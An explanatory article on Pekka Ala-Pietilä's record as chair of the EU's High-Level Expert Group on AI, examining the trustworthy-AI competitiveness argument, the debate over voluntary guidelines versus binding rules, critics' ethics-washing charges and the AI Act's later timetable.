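# Pekka Ala-Pietilä on human-centric AI and European competitiveness

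## Who is Pekka Ala-Pietilä, and what is the record of his views on AI?

Pekka Ala-Pietilä (born 1957) is a Finnish business executive who was president of the phone maker Nokia and now chairs the supervisory board of the German software company SAP. From 2018 to 2020 he chaired the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), a 52-member panel that advised the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. The panel wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, a voluntary code for organisations that build or use AI, and 33 policy and investment recommendations for EU institutions and member states. Both documents are part of the EU's work on what it calls human-centric AI, meaning AI that serves people and respects their fundamental rights. The Commission also had an economic motive, since it thought Europe was falling behind the United States and Asia in AI investment.

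Ala-Pietilä's own views on AI are harder to establish than his position suggests. He put his name to texts that 51 other people also had to accept, and his speeches survive mostly as a few lines written by someone else.

### From Nokia to AI policy

Ala-Pietilä trained in economics, not computing, and his two doctorates are honorary. According to SAP's company biography, *Dr. h.c. Pekka Ala-Pietilae*, he joined Nokia in 1984, ran its mobile phone business from 1992 to 1998 and was president of the group from 1999 to 2005. He then co-founded Blyk, a London company that gave young people free calls and texts in return for receiving advertisements, and led it until 2011.

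Since then he has mostly sat on boards. He chaired Solidium, which holds the Finnish state's shares in listed companies, and the packaging maker Huhtamaki, and he still chairs the media and learning company Sanoma and the digital-map company HERE Technologies. His post at SAP bears most on AI policy, because SAP is a large software business with an obvious interest in how the EU regulates AI. He sat on its supervisory board from 2002 to 2021, including his entire time at the AI HLEG. He returned in 2024, when shareholders elected him with 95.50% support and he succeeded Hasso Plattner as chair, according to SAP. Since January 2026 he has also chaired the board of Sitra (2025), Finland's public innovation fund.

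His work on AI policy began in Finland. He chaired the country's Artificial Intelligence Programme, often called AI Finland, from 2017 to 2019, according to both the SAP biography and a shorter CV, Cargotec's *Pekka Ala-Pietilä*. The subtitle of *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), published by Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, gives the national aim of making Finland a leading country "in the application of artificial intelligence". That aim focuses on using AI, which a small country could hope to do well without leading the world in inventing it. But this was the government's goal, so it is only indirect evidence of Ala-Pietilä's own views.

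### Why the Commission set up the group

In April 2018 the Commission published an AI strategy based on investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the expert group from inside the Commission and later wrote with Ala-Pietilä, gives the fullest account of what came next in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). She explains that by then there were too many sets of ethical principles. Governments from Denmark to Singapore, international bodies and private initiatives were all drafting their own, and a company selling across the EU's single market could not easily tell which to follow. The Commission wanted one European framework, concrete enough for a developer to act on.

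The European Commission chose the expert group's 52 members from nearly 500 applicants, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). They came from 28 countries, and 44% were women. The group included academics, company representatives, trade unionists and consumer advocates. Iris Plöger of the Federation of German Industries and Ursula Pachl of the European Consumer Organisation were among the members.

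The group had to write two documents, and its members split into a working group for each. The Ethics Guidelines would address people who develop, deploy or use AI systems in their work. The Policy Recommendations would address governments and cover both Europe's competitiveness and the case for new binding rules. The group also had to consult the European AI Alliance, an online forum that the Commission opened to anyone interested in AI.

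The group's brief linked values to competitiveness before Ala-Pietilä took the chair. According to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), Khalil Rouhana, a senior Commission official, told members in Brussels on 27 June 2018 that Europe had strong research and industry but lagged in investment, and that it had to shape AI to its own purposes and values. The Commission was aiming for €20 billion a year of investment after 2020.

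### What the chair could and could not decide

The Commission chose Ala-Pietilä as chairman. Rouhana announced the appointment partway through the group's first meeting and handed the rest of the meeting over to him. The minutes record no vote by the members. The Commission had already decided what the group would write and by when. Rouhana, not Ala-Pietilä, called for volunteers to lead the two working groups.

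The rules of procedure limited him further. As Smuha describes them, the group adopted its documents by consensus and would vote only if consensus proved impossible. Any member could decline to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. No member did so for the Ethics Guidelines, though the first page carries a notice that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in them. Like all Commission expert groups, the group could not make binding law. A chairman in this position can run meetings, press for speed and look for wording that everyone will accept, but he cannot write his own opinions into the text over the others' objections.

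There were many objections. Sabine Köszegi, a professor of labour science who sat on the group, called its discussions "intense, difficult and at times emotional". The worst dispute concerned artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can. Some members wanted the Guidelines to treat it as a risk, others did not, and they argued until the last hour of the last meeting before adoption. Smuha adds that on the most controversial points the members often did not divide by profession or interest group. Ala-Pietilä's career in business therefore does not show which side he took in these arguments.

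### The Ethics Guidelines and the timetable

The group had about nine months to write the Guidelines, and some of its members complained about the deadline. The group published a first draft on 18 December 2018 and opened it to comment for six weeks, and more than 500 people responded. The final text appeared on 8 April 2019.

Its central idea is Trustworthy AI, which has three components. An AI system, and the people and organisations behind it, should be lawful. They should also be ethical, because law can lag behind technology or fail to cover a problem, and robust, both technically and socially, because a well-meant system can still cause harm. The December draft had combined law and ethics into a single component. The group separated them after commenters complained that the draft blurred legal duties with voluntary ones.

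From EU and international human rights law the Guidelines draw four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how a system reaches its results). These are too abstract to build a product on, so the Guidelines derive seven requirements from them:

1. Human agency and oversight: people keep control of their own decisions and can supervise the system.
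2. Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attacks, gives accurate and repeatable results, and has a fallback for when it fails.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls the quality of the data and who can reach it.
4. Transparency: others can trace and explain how the system came to a result.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, design for users of all abilities and involve the people whom the system affects.
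6. Societal and environmental wellbeing: the organisation considers effects on society, democracy and the environment.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can seek redress.

The last chapter turns each requirement into questions an organisation can ask itself about a particular system. This assessment list is the most practical part of the Guidelines, and in April 2019 it was the least finished. The group had hoped to test the questions on real cases before publishing them but ran out of time, so it released the list as a pilot version and collected feedback from organisations for the rest of the year.

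The Policy Recommendations followed on 26 June 2019. The European Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year. According to the Commission, the mandate ended in July 2020, when the group presented two more documents. The final assessment list, known as ALTAI, came with a web version. The Sectoral Considerations examined how the Policy Recommendations might work in the public sector, in healthcare, and in manufacturing and the Internet of Things (networks of connected devices). The Commission says the group's idea of trustworthiness and its seven requirements guided later legislation.

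### What he said, and how it survives

His first recorded remarks as chairman are procedural and appear in a rapporteur's paraphrase at the end of the minutes of 27 June 2018. He went over the deadlines, urged the members to move quickly and asked for ideas about a subgroup on the scope of AI, insisting that it work efficiently. He also encouraged the group to exceed its own expectations and to use existing networks to get started. The minutes also include proposals from the members' breakout discussions, among them one set of AI rules across Europe and a "CERN for AI", a single research centre modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Nothing in the minutes links these proposals to Ala-Pietilä.

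In an interview with POLITICO later in 2018, he warned against overregulating AI. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a short digest of the interview, *EU ethics chair warns against premature regulation of AI*. The digest is undated, but it describes the group's drafts as due by the end of 2018, which puts the interview between late June and December of that year. According to the headline, he objected to regulating too early, but according to the text, he objected to regulating too much. These are different objections, and the digest has no direct quotations to clarify what he said. It is decent evidence that he was worried about regulation, but it doesn't establish exactly what worried him.

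On 26 June 2019, Ala-Pietilä presented the new Policy Recommendations at the AI Alliance's first assembly in Brussels. *First European AI Alliance Assembly overview* (2019), by Aphaia, a compliance consultancy that attended, lists eleven points he highlighted. Aphaia describes them as takeaways from the report, so they show what he chose, or the group had agreed, that he should present, and do not separate his opinions from the group's. The assembly's programme, published by the European Commission, also lists him as a workshop speaker that afternoon, and the order of the names suggests that his session was the one on competitiveness. An account of that session would be more useful than the list of takeaways, but Aphaia's staff attended the parallel workshop on law.

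The second assembly took place online on 9 October 2020, with about 1,900 participants. The group's mandate had expired by then, but Ala-Pietilä appeared as its chairman to present the Sectoral Considerations at the end of the opening plenary. The European Commission's event report, *Second European AI Alliance Assembly* (2020), covers his presentation in two paragraphs, which describe the document but do not quote him. Other speakers in that plenary talked at length about start-ups, talent and Europe's advantages over the United States and China, but their remarks are not evidence of his views.

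The most substantial text under his name is a chapter on global cooperation in AI governance, which he wrote with Smuha and published in 2021. It deserves more weight than any of the summaries because it is the only item from these years in which he publicly sets out an argument at length. But Smuha is a legal scholar who had already defended the group's work in print, so while the chapter is good evidence of positions Ala-Pietilä was willing to endorse, it is weaker evidence of which ideas began with him or how he would have put them on his own.

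The record of his views is thinner after 2021. On 22 February 2022 he was due to speak on a panel about how companies adopt AI. The programme entry, OECD's *AI adoption in industry and a new firm survey* (2022), describes a discussion of practical obstacles and how governments could help. It names the other panellists but does not report what he said. His signed letter to SAP's shareholders, Ala-Pietilä (2026), is clearly his own statement, but he wrote it as the company's chairman. SAP's *Annual General Meeting of Shareholders 2026* (2026) dates the letter to 27 March and introduces it as his view of the past year and of corporate governance.

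Ala-Pietilä has no known interview, speech or article that discusses generative AI or the AI Act, the binding regulation that the EU proposed in 2021 and adopted in 2024. Because of his position at SAP, readers could easily mistake the views of its chief executive, Christian Klein, for his. Klein told the Financial Times that he was "totally against regulating the technology" because regulation would damage Europe's competitiveness, according to PYMNTS. This resembles the warning in the 2018 interview, but Klein was speaking for himself and the management he leads. A German supervisory board appoints and oversees executives but does not write their public positions.

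## Why did he think trustworthy AI would help Europe compete?

In the 2021 chapter he wrote with Smuha, Ala-Pietilä argued that people and organisations will be reluctant to use AI that does not deserve their trust. The European Commission also held this view, and added that supplying trustworthy AI would give European companies an advantage over foreign rivals. The evidence that Ala-Pietilä shared this second belief is less direct. As chairman of the expert group, he publicly presented recommendations that tied trustworthy AI to Europe's competitiveness, but those recommendations came from the whole group.

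Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. An AI system that meets requirements such as security, transparency and accountability deserves trust.
2. If AI deserves trust, citizens, companies and public bodies will use more of it.
3. As they use more of it, a large market for trustworthy AI will develop.
4. European suppliers will do better in that market than their foreign rivals.

### What he argued and what the Commission added

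In *A Framework for Global Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence and its Governance*, Ala-Pietilä and Smuha (2021) argue in their own names for the connection between requirements, trust and uptake. They write that trustworthiness should come from meeting requirements in a way that others can verify. In their example, two countries demand different levels of accuracy from an AI system. Unless they agree on how to measure accuracy, neither country can tell whether a system meets the level it requires.

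They expect untrustworthy AI to hold back both innovation and adoption, among individuals as well as businesses and public bodies, so that society misses some of the benefits. This is weaker than saying that trustworthy AI will sell, since it could still fail because it is expensive or not very useful. They cite no evidence for their claim, which they seem to regard as obvious.

Their best support for it is an analogy with banks and airlines. People hand over their savings without knowing whether the bank's staff are honest, because they know that banks must follow rules and that customers can get compensation if something goes wrong. Passengers board planes for similar reasons. The analogy explains persuasively why a market for AI might need common rules. It is weaker support for selling trust as a European speciality, since passengers equally trust every airline that meets the standard.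 Ala-Pietilä and Smuha themselves write that people trust banks and airlines around the world because countries have harmonised their rules.

They write only briefly about markets, arguing that common rules would let AI products cross borders safely and let companies compete on healthy terms. But they have a world market in mind, and their argument gives no reason to expect European companies to win a special share of it.

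In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published on the same day as the Ethics Guidelines, the European Commission wrote that respect for rights makes the public readier to accept AI and helps European companies compete by "establishing a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI". It compared this brand to Europe's reputation for safe, high-quality products. Andrus Ansip, the Commission's vice-president for digital matters, called ethical AI a "win-win proposition", as Meyer (2019) reported in *Europe Thinks Ethics Is the Key to Winning the A.I. Race*.

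### Ethics as one part of an industrial programme

Ala-Pietilä's presentation of the Policy Recommendations on 26 June 2019 shows that the group thought Europe needed much else too. Aphaia recorded only the headings of his eleven takeaways, but AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019) reproduces the Commission's explanation of each. Two are mainly about protection. Governments should shield people from harm and teach them what AI can and cannot do, and they should match the strictness of rules to the risk. Two more are about method. Policymakers should treat consumer products, business products and public services differently, and work to a ten-year vision with a plan that they keep updating.

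The remaining seven are industrial policy:

- **Single market:** remove barriers to buying lawful, ethical and robust AI from anywhere in Europe, so that suppliers can compete globally from a large home market.
- **Sectoral alliances:** bring companies, researchers, public bodies and civil society together within each sector.
- **Data economy:** make data easier to share and reuse while protecting privacy, and build the infrastructure for it.
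- **Public sector:** set an example in public services and use government purchasing to encourage innovation.
- **Research:** pool Europe's research capacity and turn it into commercial as well as intellectual leadership.
- **Education:** teach relevant skills from primary school through to retraining in working life.
- **Investment:** raise both public and private spending on AI.

The single market is another reason, besides the Commission's brand, to expect European suppliers to gain. They would benefit from the size of their home market even if foreign buyers did not care about European ethics. But a common set of rules would also lower costs for American and Chinese suppliers, who can sell in that market too.

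Government purchasing matters because it could create demand before public trust grows. The group had discussed this from the start. According to the European Commission's minutes of June 2018, members at a session chaired by Ala-Pietilä proposed that public bodies buy systems that would showcase European AI. They also suggested a European quality mark for data. A year later, *The Ethics Guidelines*, a report from the European risk managers' federation FERMA, highlighted government purchasing from start-ups and small firms as a practical part of the programme, along with regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new ideas with fewer regulatory barriers.

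The Sectoral Considerations, which Ala-Pietilä presented at the October 2020 assembly, applied this programme to public services, healthcare and manufacturing. The document drew on workshops the group held that April, according to the summary *HLEGAI Sectoral Considerations on the Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. Participants regarded trustworthiness as a "crucial feature of European AI", but they worried about a shortage of skills and wanted better data that different systems could exchange. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a member of the expert group, reported that participants thought existing law and the Ethics Guidelines already provided a good framework. If that is right, more trust would not have been enough to get AI into factories and hospitals, because they also needed skilled people and better data.

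At the same event Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, said that Europe needed a human-centric approach to build a leading AI industry. The European Commission's report attributes no such statement to Ala-Pietilä.

### Chivot's objection

Eline Chivot, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, criticized the economic case on the day the Ethics Guidelines appeared. Meyer describes the Center as an affiliate of a prominent US tech-industry lobbying group. Chivot welcomed the plan to test the Guidelines before legislating, but she thought that "beating the competition on ethics rather than on value and accuracy" was "a losing strategy". She argued that pessimism about AI would make people more hostile to it, and that too much attention to ethics would hold back good products in pursuit of perfect ones. She also saw no evidence that people will trust AI only if someone can explain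 it to them.

Chivot's contrast between ethics and accuracy is partly false. The Guidelines include accuracy under technical robustness, so a product that gives wrong answers does not satisfy them, however good the supplier's intentions. A better reply is that suppliers can compete on accuracy only if buyers can check it. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems may have no good way to compare them, and may buy the worse one because its supplier is better at selling. Ala-Pietilä and Smuha were not answering Chivot, but their point about agreed measurement applies here. Common tests and independent audits give the more accurate product a better chance of being chosen.

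Paul Suetens, a professor of medical imaging at KU Leuven, gave a real example at the October 2020 assembly. He had coordinated the development of an AI tool that analysed chest scans for COVID-19 in 65 hospitals. According to the European Commission's report, he said that trust remains a problem even when an AI system can be shown to outperform humans, and that his team had spent half its time on regulation and approvals. That is a heavy burden, and Chivot was right that somebody has to bear it.

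Her doubt about explanations has also held up fairly well. In *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered online experiment asking 240 people whether they would share data with transparent and opaque AI systems. They found no significant difference. Participants who already trusted AI in general were more willing to share, especially with the transparent system. Sharing data is not the same as buying a product, and an experiment of this size could miss a small effect, but it doesn't support the idea that transparency by itself wins people over.

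### A condition of sale or an advantage over rivals?

Even if Chivot was wrong and buyers do insist on trustworthy AI, European suppliers gain an advantage only if their rivals cannot or will not meet the same standard. A bank needs a licence to operate, but having one does not win it customers from other licensed banks. Trust in this case is a condition of sale, which is the kind of trust that Ala-Pietilä and Smuha's analogy supports.

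Foreign companies could probably meet the European standard too. Meyer notes that Google and IBM had representatives on the expert group that wrote it. The European Commission also wanted companies from outside the EU to join the trial of the Guidelines, and it sought common ground with Japan, Canada and Singapore. It was trying to build a distinctive European brand and also to persuade the rest of the world to adopt the same principles, but wider adoption would make the brand less distinctive.

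American suppliers have since adopted the argument. A commentary in Fortune (2026), linked to IBM, urges Europe to use its established companies and "regulatory rigor" to lead in trusted AI for business. A company like IBM could profit from selling Europe the technology for this.

European suppliers might still get a temporary lead by learning the rules early, or a longer one if buyers associate Europe with safe products. Europe could also gain by using AI, whoever supplies it. For example, a factory that trusts an American system enough to install it may become more productive. This is probably the most defensible form of the argument. It fits what Ala-Pietilä wrote about uptake by companies and institutions, as well as the aim of the Finnish programme he chaired, which was to lead in applying AI. But the interviewee in an interview published by LUT University (2025) expected nearly all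 companies to be using standard AI systems fairly soon. Such systems would give no company a competitive advantage, even if they made all of them much more productive.

### Do buyers reward trustworthy AI?

Recent experiments give some support to the link between trust and uptake. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) tested certification labels for trustworthy AI in three studies. People who saw a label trusted the system more and were more inclined to use it, and a label that listed the principles behind it worked better than a plain one. Seeing a labelled system also made people trust unlabelled systems less. That would help certified suppliers and hurt uncertified ones, but it also gives some support to Chivot's worry that talk of trustworthiness can make other AI look suspect.

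In the first study, researchers recruited 128 volunteers through social media and direct messages and compared those who saw a label with those who did not. The volunteers' average age was about 28, and 68% lived in Germany. They made no real purchases and only reported what they intended to do, which is often a poor guide to what people buy.

Other research on labels is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) and *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) both review earlier studies, some of which found that labels had no effect on trust. This may be because a label adds little when a system already seems trustworthy. If so, certification would help an unknown European start-up more than a famous supplier, which could help Europe compete.

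In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people hypothetical smart fridges and voice assistants with labels for low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. She then showed them two versions of a product and asked what percentage more they would pay for the better-labelled one. They would pay a higher premium for more protection. But this premium depends on a worse-labelled product being on sale too, so if every supplier reaches the top level, none can charge extra for it.

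*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks for people, distinguishes whether people would pay from how much they would pay. People who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay something, with an odds ratio of 1.45 for a one-time payment and 1.52 for a monthly one (a ratio above 1 means the odds rise with trust). Among those willing to pay, trust had no significant association with the amount. One would expect this pattern if trust were a condition of sale, though the study measured trust in AI generally, not in particular suppliers.

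A consumer survey is more encouraging. According to Bernama's *Usercentrics*, a June 2026 press release, 52% of consumers said they would pay more for brands that are open about how they use AI with their data, and would accept an average premium of 7%. In Germany, 73% said so, with an average premium of 9%. But Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, commissioned the survey, and consumers may not pay the premium they say they would accept.

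### Have European companies gained?

There is no good evidence that customers have favoured European AI for being trustworthy. Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues (2025) analysed the market in *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act* for the Big Data Value Association, a European industry and research body that favours the trustworthy-AI strategy. They put the EU's share of global AI activity at only 15–17%, found no independent data on the growth of trustworthy AI as a separate market, and called it "uncertain" whether complying with the rules will give companies an advantage. The closest market they could measure, for tools that help companies govern AI and manage its risks, was worth about $2.1 billion worldwide in 2023. Some European firms sell such tools, but sales of compliance tools do not show that customers prefer European AI.

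EU institutions still describe the advantage as a possibility. In 2019 Commissioner Mariya Gabriel said that trustworthy AI "can become" a competitive advantage, according to AIhub. In its *Apply AI Strategy*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, backed the Commission's plan for wider use of AI and said that building trustworthy AI "can be" Europe's competitive advantage.

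Byrne and colleagues cite Eurostat figures showing that the share of EU enterprises with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.0% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024. They link the recent growth largely to ChatGPT and similar systems, which made AI much easier to adopt. ChatGPT is American, so this growth does not obviously benefit European suppliers. Adoption also varies widely within the EU. About 70% of large companies in Finland use AI, compared with roughly a third in France and Italy. All three countries share the same EU guidelines and most of the same rules, so those cannot explain the gap. Byrne and colleagues point to national conditions and to how far companies had already digitised.

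## How much regulation did he want, and how were the voluntary guidelines defended?

Ala-Pietilä warned Europeans in 2018 against regulating AI too much, but he did not argue for leaving it unregulated. According to the IAPP digest of his POLITICO interview, he thought Europe's economic success would depend on a regulatory framework for AI that encourages innovation. A year later he presented recommendations that included binding rules for some uses of AI, and his 2021 chapter with Smuha also allowed for such rules. He is not known to have said how much regulation would be too much.

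### The appeal to Solow

To support his warning he pointed to Robert Solow, an American economist who won the Nobel prize in 1987 for his work on why economies grow. Solow split growth into three parts:

output growth = technological progress + (capital's share × capital growth) + (labour's share × labour growth)

Capital means things like machines and buildings. Its share is the fraction of national income that goes to its owners, and labour's share is the rest, which goes to workers. Economists can't measure technological progress directly, so they count as progress whatever growth remains after they subtract the contributions of capital and labour.

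To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose capital receives a third of national income and grows by 3% a year, the workforce grows by 0.3%, and technological progress adds 1 percentage point to growth. Capital then contributes 1 point and labour 0.2, so output grows by 2.2% a year. If a badly designed AI law cut the contribution from technological progress to 0.8 points, growth would fall to 2%. After twenty years the economy would be almost 4% smaller than without the law.

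This is a reasonable worry for Europe. A country whose workforce barely grows cannot get much growth from labour, and in Solow's theory each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before. Lasting growth in living standards therefore has to come from technology.

But the formula does not show whether a particular rule slows progress or speeds it up. If the same law made hospitals and factories confident enough to install AI sooner, and progress rose to 1.2%, growth would be 2.4%. Ala-Pietilä and Smuha argued in 2021 that untrustworthy AI holds back uptake, which gives a reason to expect some rules to have this effect. Output growth also leaves out much of what regulation is for, such as protecting people from being wrongly refused a loan by a biased system. Judging a law with Solow's formula requires evidence of how that law affects research, investment and adoption, and the digest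 contains none.

### From voluntary guidelines to binding rules

Before appointing Ala-Pietilä, the Commission had already decided that the Ethics Guidelines of April 2019 would be voluntary, so their status is little evidence of what he wanted, even though it fits his warning. The Commission also did not rule out a law. According to Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, it gave itself a year to see whether organisations followed the seven requirements or whether it needed to regulate.

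Less than three months later the group published its Policy Recommendations, which favoured risk-based regulation and a survey of the EU laws that already applied to AI, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*. Inside Privacy (2019), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, reports that the group wanted lawmakers to consider compulsory trustworthiness assessments for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, and that it said AI systems should have to disclose that they are not human. Smuha adds that the group wanted the EU to consider compulsory traceability and auditability for high-impact systems, and oversight before use. These measures would have turned parts of the voluntary Guidelines into law.

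The group thought, however, that EU data protection law might be too rigid about researchers' access to public data, and also too weak because it did not extend transparency requirements to non-personal data. In practice, "proportionate" regulation roughly means relaxing some rules and strengthening others, rather than simply adding more. When Ala-Pietilä presented the recommendations, one of his eleven points was that the strictness of rules should match the risk.

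Ala-Pietilä and Smuha take a similar view in their 2021 chapter, writing that not every aspect of AI "must be governed by regulation" and that some problems are better dealt with locally. The tools they describe range from an organisation's own guidelines to sector-wide standards and national and international law. But they also warn that AI can threaten human rights, democracy and the rule of law in new ways. Most of the rules that cover AI predate its widespread use, and some do not deal with it adequately. Ala-Pietilä and Smuha therefore recommend examining these rules and changing or adding to them where necessary.

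Ala-Pietilä probably didn't change his mind about how much to regulate. Wanting an innovation-friendly framework in 2018 is consistent with accepting strict rules for risky uses in 2019 and denying in 2021 that everything needs a law. The emphasis did change, since the digest is entirely about the danger of too much regulation, while the chapter is at least as much about gaps.

There is less evidence about when he wanted to regulate, and his view may have changed. Only the IAPP headline suggests that he wanted to wait. By 2021 he and Smuha were stressing the need to act quickly because AI was spreading so fast, but they were writing about international cooperation in general, not legislation.

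Supporting proportionate rules consistently is also easy, because almost nobody favours disproportionate ones. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC and Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, shared responsibility for drafting the group's recommendations. Pachl thought that voluntary guidelines were far too little, while DIGITALEUROPE saw little need for stricter laws. People with such different views can agree that rules should fit the risk but disagree about which uses are risky and what suppliers must do about them. Ala-Pietilä is not known to have answered either question.

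### Metzinger and the red lines

Some members of his own group had the opposite worry, that industry was using the voluntary guidelines to avoid regulation, which critics call ethics washing. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, made this accusation in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019.

According to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the Guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best text in the world on the subject. He found them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He thought the idea of trustworthy AI made no sense, because only people can be trustworthy, and an unscrupulous company with a robust AI system would do harm more effectively. In his view, the talk of trust was about developing future markets, and ethics was decoration for an investment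 strategy.

The Commission had never hidden its interest in those markets, so the economic motive alone is a weak accusation. Metzinger made the more serious charge that industry organises ethical debates "to buy time" and to prevent or delay effective regulation, in a passage that Haggstrom (2019) quotes in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Haggstrom agreed, but he was not neutral, since he had helped Metzinger with text that the group left out of the Guidelines. Both men praised the Guidelines' grounding in fundamental rights.

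Metzinger's main evidence concerned "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. As Klöver and Fanta tell it, the group gave the job of defining them to Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops they had a list that included:

- research on autonomous weapons
- scoring of citizens, as in China
- automated identification of people by facial recognition
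- AI systems that conceal what they are

Industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document, and it did. In slides dated 19 March 2019, Metzinger (2019) already complained that no non-negotiable red lines remained. The final Guidelines discuss covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons only as "critical concerns".

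Industry had enough members to press its case. Klöver and Fanta count 23 company representatives among the 52 members, or 26 including lobbying associations, compared with four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. They count SAP three times, through its AI expert Markus Noga, DIGITALEUROPE, and Ala-Pietilä's seat on SAP's supervisory board.

That seat gave Ala-Pietilä an interest in the outcome, but it is not evidence of how he acted as chair. Pachl said Bonefeld-Dahl made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, who do not describe Ala-Pietilä playing any part in the deletion. The extracts from Metzinger's article do not mention him.

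The academic paper *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) presents Metzinger's account as a particularly striking case of ethics washing. His account is first-hand, and Pachl supports it on the main point, but both were on the losing side. Not every cut came from industry. The group also removed a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that develop their own consciousness or morality, leaving only a footnote that recorded the disagreement. Klöver and Fanta report that Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, both academics, had threatened to leave the group if those concerns stayed in.

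### How Smuha answered

Ala-Pietilä is not known to have replied to these criticisms. The fullest defence came from Smuha, who had been involved in the work as the group's coordinator.

She argued that people who objected to voluntary guidelines were blaming the wrong body, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and no expert group can make law. This is a fair defence of the group, but the complaint still applies to the Commission. Metzinger had said that politicians, too, sometimes use ethics as a substitute for regulation.

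Smuha also pointed out that many EU laws already applied to AI, that the Commission was reviewing several of them, and that nobody had declared a pause on new ones. The group had set up a small legal task force to remove any suggestion that ethics could replace law, and the final text states that the Guidelines "do not intend to substitute" current or future regulation. This is a good answer to the claim that the Guidelines weakened companies' legal duties, but a weaker one to the charge of buying time, because guidelines with such a disclaimer can still delay regulation.

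There is some evidence of delay inside the group. According to Klöver and Fanta, it suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared the Guidelines would be late. Molavi Vasse'i's *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), published in the same journal as Smuha's defence, called the Guidelines "A Procrastination of Effective Law Enforcement".

Smuha also argued that no faction could have imposed its views, because the group worked by consensus and every member signed. This is the weakest part of her defence. Consensus stops a faction from forcing its own wording into a text, but it also makes it easy to block other people's wording. Even without a majority, industry could get the red lines removed by objecting until the others preferred a weaker document to none.

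Her reply about the content is better. Under the Guidelines, some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and nobody should develop or use a system in a form that involves an ethically unacceptable trade-off. Metzinger acknowledges in his slides that such cases can arise. But unlike a ban on citizen scoring, a warning about unacceptable trade-offs leaves developers to judge for themselves which of their products to rule out.

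Smuha's best evidence is the group's later Policy Recommendations, which proposed looking at binding rules for the "critical concerns" and brought back the phrase "red lines". *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) notes that the group now gave examples of uses it wanted to prohibit. That might weaken the charge of ethics washing, although it still matters that the Guidelines left them out. In 2021, Ala-Pietilä used the phrase himself when he and Smuha wrote that common rules and standards could stop AI products from crossing "red lines" and harming individuals or society.

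### The AI Act

The voluntary guidelines did not prevent a law, if anyone in industry had hoped they would. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised AI legislation within her first 100 days, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles (2025). She missed that deadline. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a discussion document, and two ethicists from the expert group complained that the Commission had ignored its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

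The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then added a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The EU published the final law in July 2024.

The Act's preamble cites the Ethics Guidelines and lists their seven requirements as non-binding principles. Some reappear in its binding rules, which give suppliers of high-risk systems duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. But the Act is structured more like the Policy Recommendations. The Guidelines apply the same seven requirements to every AI system, while the Act imposes most of its duties on the riskier ones, in line with the principle Ala-Pietilä presented in June 2019.

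Some of Metzinger's red lines also became law. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. It requires disclosure for AI that could pass as human. It excludes military AI, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons.

### The delays of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to delay and simplify parts of the Act, and the European Parliament adopted the AI part in June 2026. Mills (2026) describes the resulting timetable in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The main duties for standalone high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. High-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already covers have until August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing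 with an AI system took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026.

The Omnibus simplifies duties for smaller organisations but adds restrictions on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article by the policy scholar Philip Haynes.

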